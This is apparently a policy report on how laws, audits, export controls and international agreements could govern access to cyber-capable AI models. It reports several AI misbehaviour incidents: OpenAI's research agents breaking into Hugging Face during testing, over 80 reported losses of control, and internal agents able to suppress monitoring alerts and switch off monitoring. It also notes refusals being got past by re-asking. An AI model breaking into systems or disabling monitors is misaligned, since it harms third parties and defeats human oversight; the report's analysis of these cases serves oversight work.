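| Message board used by OpenAI's agents in training | From 12 May | An OpenAI team saw some of it around 26 May | By OpenAI, on 5 August | Outside the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI recognised its own role on 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face, OpenAI and their outside security advisers; METR and Redwood for the agents' behaviour |
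| Anthropic's three breaches | During evaluations dating back to April | Anthropic, by 30 July | By Anthropic, on 30 July | The three organisations, if they kept logs |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Known by 10 September | To the Australian government, on 10 September | The Australian government, if the portal's logs survive |

The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the company detected it and chose to publish. A victim that has not noticed an attack depends on the developer to tell it, and may have lost its own evidence by then. If the Medicare portal kept its logs for 30 days, they would have been deleted 54 days before the government heard about the incident. Journalists can help when neither side has published anything, as Bloomberg did in April by reporting the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

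Incidents involving Google's Gemini and a Meta model occurred during tests by Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. In such cases, the developer, the testing firm and the target may each hold only some of the relevant records.

The Hugging Face, Anthropic and Irregular cases all arose from testing, which a register of approved customers would not normally cover. A developer that wants to show who is using its model would also have to list its own evaluations and those of outside testers, and record which systems each test is supposed to reach. Those records would have made it easier to compare OpenAI's logs with a victim's report, but a victim would still need a way to obtain that comparison. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack had the company's consent.

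## Which duties are binding, and who can enforce them?

METR and Redwood could read the Hugging Face transcripts only because OpenAI let them. Several laws now let public authorities demand information from AI developers without their consent, and some carry large fines. Most of the laws require a developer to write a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. None clearly requires anyone to confirm who is using a cyber-capable model or what they are doing with it.

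| Instrument | Status | Outside check on the developer | What it requires on customer access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can demand records and evaluate models | The developer must reduce the risk of misuse, largely by means it chooses |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | The developer must follow its own published policy |
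| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None required | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audit | Probably only what the developer's policy promises |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Optional audits | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | External auditor | Nothing specific to customers |
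| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | A verifier could examine access, but does not have to |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning any large-scale harm from the most capable models, including cyber attacks. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold probably covers every leading cyber-capable model on the European market.

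The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer can also be fined for refusing access or giving a misleading answer.

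The Commission would not need an invitation to evaluate a model on the EU market, whereas ENISA had to negotiate for access to Mythos 5. It is less clear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, like the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. A developer that relies on vetting would therefore have to explain to the AI Office why vetting is enough. But neither the Act nor the code specifies what proof of identity a customer should give, or calls for anyone outside the company to check the customer list. The Commission could request the list only if it had a reason to look.

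### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 was the first US law to regulate frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

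Suppose a developer's framework promises that only vetted users can reach its least restricted model, but six unapproved accounts can reach it too. The developer has broken its own framework, so the attorney general could sue under SB 53. The case would be much harder if the framework had promised only "appropriate access controls". SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, although it forbids misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general would also have to find out about the six accounts, and SB 53 does not require anyone to look for them.

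Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the duty to report. The duty also would not apply if an approved customer used a model to steal a company's data, unless the theft was part of a catastrophe.

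New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor required to test compliance with the framework could well find the six accounts, but only if the framework contained specific commitments about access.

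### Optional auditors in California

SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates an official status for auditors of AI companies. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", covering their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit.

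CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission on AI safety. Legislators removed the commission and gave a smaller job to an existing agency. The result may still be useful, because a regulator or customer that wants an audit will have a list of qualified firms to choose from. It could also help Illinois, where developers will need auditors in the same year.

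A related California measure on AI auditors, AB 1405, was still a bill in March 2026, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. One version legislators considered would have required auditors to enrol with the state and barred them from retaliating against employees who reported violations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That would protect a junior auditor who reported that their firm had ignored evidence of unapproved accounts, but not the developer's employee who had pointed out the accounts.

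### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is the only one of these instruments that has already led several large companies to agree to outside checks in the United States. But no court can enforce it, and each company decides what its auditor examines. For example, OpenAI counts its four outside assessors towards the accord, but none of them is examining customer access.

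A company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it might still be sued for deception, because consumer-protection law forbids companies to mislead the public. The government could also use federal contracts to put pressure on developers. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed withholding contracts from large developers whose models fail a security review, CNA reported. Federal testing was voluntary then and remains so under Executive Order 14409.

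### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go furthest in requiring outside checks. Larger companies would have to meet the duties in their own row of this table and in the rows above it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
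| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

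The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework. The verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough, so a company could not avoid criticism by promising little. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would send each report to the government and the company at the same time. Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

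A verifier could use these powers to compare a developer's customer list with its live settings and find the six accounts, but the bill doesn't require this. The verifier would assess "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers help with a cyber weapon, so misuse by customers is relevant, but a verifier with limited time might put alignment or biological weapons first. The verifier would also have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that.

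The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is wider than California's. It includes any loss of control of a model, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted. It also includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, but not unauthorised use of a model that stays on the developer's servers. Anthropic would therefore not have had to report the uninvited users of Mythos Preview in April if they only sent the model prompts.

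A restricted launch could also delay what the public learns. A developer could postpone publishing its report on a new model while it offered the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, provided that it sent the report to the government. The early months of a trusted access programme could meet these conditions, in which case outsiders would know least about the model while its developer considered it too dangerous for general release.

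Regulation would be the simplest way to cover customer access. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could include rules on vetting users and keeping records of approvals. The annual auditor would then have to check them. But the Under Secretary could not extend the law to models below the computing threshold, because the bill only allows the official to raise it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some cyber-capable models could fall outside the law.

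### Emergency orders and state laws

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to particular people or to one route of access, so the government could suspend one tier of a trusted access programme without shutting down the model.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and then in court. Anthropic received much less explanation when Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos in June. The summary describes emergency orders as the only way for a federal body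 to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but a future administration could still use export controls and argue that it was doing so for a different reason.

In exchange, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Supporters of the state laws would be trading duties that already exist, or soon will, for stronger ones that Congress may never pass.

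LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

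### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent enforcement action so far relies on general laws much older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. It also claims that unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community.

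OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Other parts of the case are still allegations:

- **Foreseeability.** Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's own report describes warnings that its staff missed, which helps Bonta, but a court would have to decide what the company should have expected.
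- **The number of incidents.** The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyber attacks.
- **Deception.** Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety were misleading. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

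OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

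The suit could also produce evidence that no voluntary investigation has produced. In a civil case, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Bonta's lawyers could ask about the missed warnings, which were outside METR and Redwood's scope. But the case is about OpenAI's own agents, so it would reveal little about approved customers unless the two subjects overlapped.

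### Other investigations

Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announces a joint demand by several attorneys general. It says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation. Mistakes like this are a good reason to treat officials' accusations as unproven until someone has tested them.

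The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. One of its officials confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and this one may end without a case. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices without a law about AI. If a developer falsely told customers that it vetted everyone with access to a cyber-capable model, the FTC could take the developer to court.

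In the EU, the Commission would normally start with a request for information, which doesn't accuse the company of anything. The request could establish basic facts about a trusted access programme, such as how many customers are in each tier and how many approvals the developer has withdrawn.

### How much of an audit should be public?

The FRONTIER Act would require a company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit or verifier's report within 30 days. The company could remove trade secrets and anything that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to describe what it had removed and why.

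A developer could also remove details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A trusted access programme is a risk-prevention mechanism, so the developer might use this exception to hide almost everything an auditor found about its customers. If officials thought a redaction in a verifier's report went too far, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it. Journalists and foreign governments could not ask for a review, and could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get the verifier's reports.

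Companies can reasonably keep some information secret. Goyal and colleagues note that developers resist giving auditors access partly to protect trade secrets and private data, and that even ordinary API access can help someone copy a model or find ways around its safeguards. Publishing an audit could also help thieves, who would know which keys to steal if it revealed that expired keys kept working for nine days.

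This argument is weaker for flaws that the company has already fixed. An audit could set a date for releasing each redacted passage, following the usual practice for disclosing software flaws. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked for time limits on redactions, but the FRONTIER Act's redaction rules include none.

The trade-secret argument is also weaker for customer access than for research, because an auditor can report on unapproved accounts without naming customers or describing how the model works.

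Showing the full report only to a regulator protects secrets well, and a regulator can impose penalties, which other readers can't. But everyone else must then trust the regulator, which may be reluctant to embarrass a company that the government relies on. A British hospital or a German security agency would have particular reason to want more than the US government's assurance. For audits of access, the best compromise seems to be to give the regulator the full report and publish a summary with the main figures.

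### Protection for whistleblowers

A regulator may never learn of a false claim unless an employee reports it. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. A salesperson who saw a manager approve a customer without the proper checks might not be protected, because managing such risks is not part of their job.

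EU law protects a wider range of workers who report breaches of the AI Act. At the US federal level, the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act included protections for AI employees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no section on whistleblowers. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. An employee could use that route, but confidentiality offers little protection when so few people knew about the incident that the company can guess who reported it.

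### Who pays if an audit is wrong?

Legislators have considered protecting developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit, as the original SB 813 would have done. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes this protection as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. In the version CalMatters quotes, the protection was a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

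The enacted law is more cautious. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met one of the state's recognised standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A hospital could argue, for instance, that the audit was out of date or did not cover customer accounts.

The FRONTIER Act would instead shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Even then, the person suing would need clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost only money, for example, would have no claim against a verifier, however careless the verifier had been.

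The practical case for this immunity is that a small audit firm could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few firms would want the job if they might have to. But immunity also removes one of the main reasons to be thorough, and the bill relies on licensing to replace it. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had verified fell short of the required safety level, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives verifiers a good reason to report problems they find, but they would lose their licence over problems they missed only if the government found them.

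## What happens when the model is outside the company's control?

A regulator can fine a developer for giving an unapproved customer access to a model, but it can do little about a copy that the developer doesn't run. Vetting, logging and revocation depend on customers sending their requests to machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Anyone with their own copy of a cyber-capable model, or a good imitation of one, can use it without approval.

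### Published, stolen and imitated models

A developer can publish a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, or someone can steal them. A rival can also distill the model by sending it many prompts through ordinary accounts and training another model on the answers. For cyber work, the most valuable answers are probably records of long sessions in which the original model tries one approach, fails and tries another. The new model has some of the original's skills but different weights, so a search for copied files would not reveal it.

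| Control | Weights published | Weights stolen | Model imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Anyone can download the model | The thief decides who gets the copy | May keep the imitator out, but doesn't apply to users of the imitation |
| Logs | Kept only if whoever runs a copy keeps them | May show the theft, but not later use | May show the imitator collecting answers, but not later use |
| Safeguards | Users can remove them | The thief can remove them | The imitation has only what its maker adds |
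| Revocation | Impossible | Impossible | The developer can close the imitator's accounts, but can't recall the answers |

Some records of how people use a published model may still exist, because large models need expensive hardware that many people rent. According to the policy group Aspen Digital, open-weight models are the most popular ones on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted by other companies. Those companies could check their customers and keep logs, much as a developer does. But an attacker can choose a host that does neither, or buy the hardware.

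Publishing a model's weights makes its capability easier to verify, because anyone with enough computing power can test it without asking the developer for access or for a version with the safeguards off.

### How long is the head start?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models that performed about as well. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's release.

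On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a lag of five months. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests through most of 2025.

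That estimate understates V4-Pro's lag. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models at cyber work, so its lag on long attacks was more than seven months. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

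Safeguards barely affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times. The price difference between models may matter more to an attacker. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although this wouldn't help much if the model always got stuck at the same step.

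AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 exploited flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading US models. Its safeguards did not block this work. The Decoder says distillation might explain the gap. That would make sense, since a distilled model learns only from the answers its developer can collect from another model, and US developers block many requests for exploits.

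Open-weight models can score far below the frontier and still be only a short time behind it, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 raised frontier scores sharply in April. If Mythos Preview's lead were also 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

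### Ordinary models with better software

Instead of waiting for a better model, an attacker may be able to get better results from an existing one with a harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos used a harness with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both commercially available, to replicate Mythos's findings. Aisle, a security start-up, claims that its harnesses let widely available and open-source models match or exceed Mythos's findings in some open-source code.

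These results need some caution, because a flaw is easier to find when you know that someone else has found it, and Aisle has a commercial interest in its claim. Finding flaws in source code is also only one part of attacking a defended network. But the results suggest that a government can't measure a model's capability once and rely on the answer. A test before release, such as the NSA's classified benchmark, can't measure what the model could do with a harness written six months later. If the weights are public by then, the developer can't respond by tightening the safeguards.

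Attackers already use open-weight models. In October, CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 14 of them banned outright and 26 requiring a licence. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of any large model that meets at least one of these tests:

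- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use

By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold and four had reached the second, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The third test is vague, because rankings often disagree and a model might qualify on one narrow measure. Ding and Anderson report that the draft would also ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Attackers and defenders use many of the same capabilities, so this ban could cover many models that defenders want.

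The licensing rules were a draft, but a temporary registration system took effect immediately. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or transfers control of it to a foreign owner. It must give the recipient, the user and the purpose on the registration form. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights.

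If so, the ministry would learn which advanced models a company planned to publish, but not who later downloaded them or what they did. Foreign governments would learn even less, unless China chose to share the register. The licensing rules also would not cover technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final.

### Weaker or withheld models

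Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, but first carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

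If the weights are public, outsiders can test whether a developer has reduced a model's offensive abilities, but it is harder to judge how long the reduction will last. Leaving hacking material out of the original training data should last longer than training a model to refuse, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls this a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but says that no current method can eliminate the risk.

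These choices will also make the lag harder to interpret. If the next Chinese open-weight models do badly on AISI's tests, their developers may have fallen behind or held something back.

Withholding the weights lets Alibaba vet users, keep logs and close accounts. But AISI would need Alibaba's help to test the model fully. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused its requests, and a team in the same position could not run Alibaba's model privately. If someone used Alibaba's model to attack a foreign hospital, the hospital would depend on Alibaba or the Chinese authorities for the session logs.

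### The US rule on rented chips

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one candidate, because people need them to train a large model and to run it for many users.

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to Chinese companies. Until recently, these companies could apparently still rent the same chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to close this gap took effect on 19 November.

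Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work as one system. A data centre that starts serving such customers later must also get a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

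The rule should help the US government learn more about who rents large amounts of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information, Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. But none of these records would show which model a customer runs or what the customer does with the answers.

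As with the June restriction on Anthropic, it is uncertain whether existing law covers remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought its existing powers were insufficient.

The same rule formally repealed the controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models in BIS's January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The government had never enforced those controls. China is therefore moving towards licences for weights as the United States drops its own, although the June restriction suggests that Commerce still claims some power over access to particular models.

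### Could states check each other's restraint?

A state is unlikely to hold back its own developers if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check this for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It is a working paper and had not had formal peer review.

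Suppose two states agree that no large new model may go into wide use until it passes an agreed cyber test. Each state has to confirm that the other's declared data centres did the work that was reported, and that the model in use is the one that was tested. Each also has to confirm that the other has no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence for confirming this.

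| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | A state may have to trust a rival's chip supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both states have inspected copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors in data centres | Meters measure power use, and a trusted computer re-runs part of the declared work | The method needs new sensors and a separate trusted cluster |
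| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Those who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

The layers can catch different kinds of cheating. A developer might declare that 20,000 chips were used in March to answer customers' questions, when half of them were training a new model. The network taps could detect this, because chips training a model together exchange data in a different pattern from chips answering separate questions. If someone had tampered with the taps, an engineer might still report the training run, or inspectors might notice that two managers gave different accounts of how the chips were used.

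Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. The personnel layers could start soonest, because they need little new technology. It will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers solve several problems, and nobody has built or seriously tested many of the devices. States would also hesitate to let a rival put monitoring equipment in their most important data centres, because it could be used to steal secrets or give an attacker a way in. Baker and colleagues suggest joint inspection of the devices and methods that check data without revealing it.

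Even perfect monitoring could show only that a developer had followed the agreed technical rule. If a better harness later let the model do what the cyber test was supposed to rule out, the risk would increase even though both states had kept their promises.

### Why copies are harder to detect than training runs

A rough calculation shows how much easier it is to find a large training run than a copied model. It assumes that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A model with two trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up one terabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights takes at least 13 chips, and using 16 leaves some working memory.

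| Activity | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^26 operations in 90 days | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Training with 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, about the size of China's largest known runs | About 6,400 | 9 megawatts |
| Running one copy of a two-trillion-parameter model | 16 | 22 kilowatts |

A 45-megawatt site needs a large power connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which are hard to hide. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help to reveal a project of this size. But the sixteen chips needed to run one copy of the model fit in two servers and use about as much power as eight electric kettles. Even 1% of a 50,000-chip data centre could run about 30 copies.

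The American rule on rented chips has the same limit. With 750 H100s, it would take more than two years to match China's largest known training runs, so the threshold is an obstacle to training. But the same chips could run more than 40 copies of a two-trillion-parameter model. A customer could also spread the copies across unlinked data centres, because the copies don't need to communicate with each other, unlike chips training a model together.

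Monitoring large training runs is still worthwhile because it could limit how many new cyber-capable models appear and give governments some warning. But it can't bring back a model that is already public. It will also become less useful if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, or to get more from an existing model through distillation and better harnesses.

### Earlier controls on hacking tools

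States have tried to control hacking tools before. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates the export controls of 42 states on weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013, its members added products for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software" to the control list, mainly because Western companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

The wording was too broad. It also covered technology for developing intrusion software, which could include a working exploit that a researcher sent to a foreign software maker to prove that a bug was serious. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the controls in 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department never adopted that version. In 2017, the members added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The United States published its rule only in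 2021, eight years after the original decision. China's proposed ban on attack tools could cause the same problem if it has no similar exemptions.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. Neither Israel nor China is a member, though Israel, home to the spyware company NSO Group, follows the arrangement's lists.

Export controls had some effect on companies with offices, staff and customers. In 2016, Italy revoked the broad export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team, a year after hackers leaked its internal files. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group over the sale of spyware to Turkey without a licence. Campaign groups had filed a complaint based on technical analysis of the spyware four years earlier. In both cases, important evidence came from outside the licensing system.

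In 2024, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, which brings together governments, companies and researchers to deal with the market for commercial hacking tools and services. In April 2025, it produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which more than 20 supported. The code covers how governments regulate the companies that sell these tools and how governments oversee their own use of the tools. Governments are major customers, so they can put pressure on a company by refusing to buy from it, but they have no such influence over someone who downloads a model for free.

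The victims of an attack can sometimes provide evidence that a supplier won't. WhatsApp sued NSO after discovering in 2019 that NSO's spyware had used WhatsApp's servers to reach about 1,400 users' phones. In 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut the damages sharply but barred NSO from targeting the service. Victims can collect this kind of evidence even when an attacker uses a private copy of a model. It may reveal the attacker's methods and servers, but it will rarely show which model was involved.

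### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the US statement uses the term "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on models.

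In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Sharing test methods would be a useful start, because the two countries can't verify that a model passed a cyber test until they agree on the test. Neither would have to show the other its results.

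After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Other countries therefore have only Bessent's description, and the two governments may later disagree about what they promised.

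The incident channel is more concrete, but as of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on when to warn each other.

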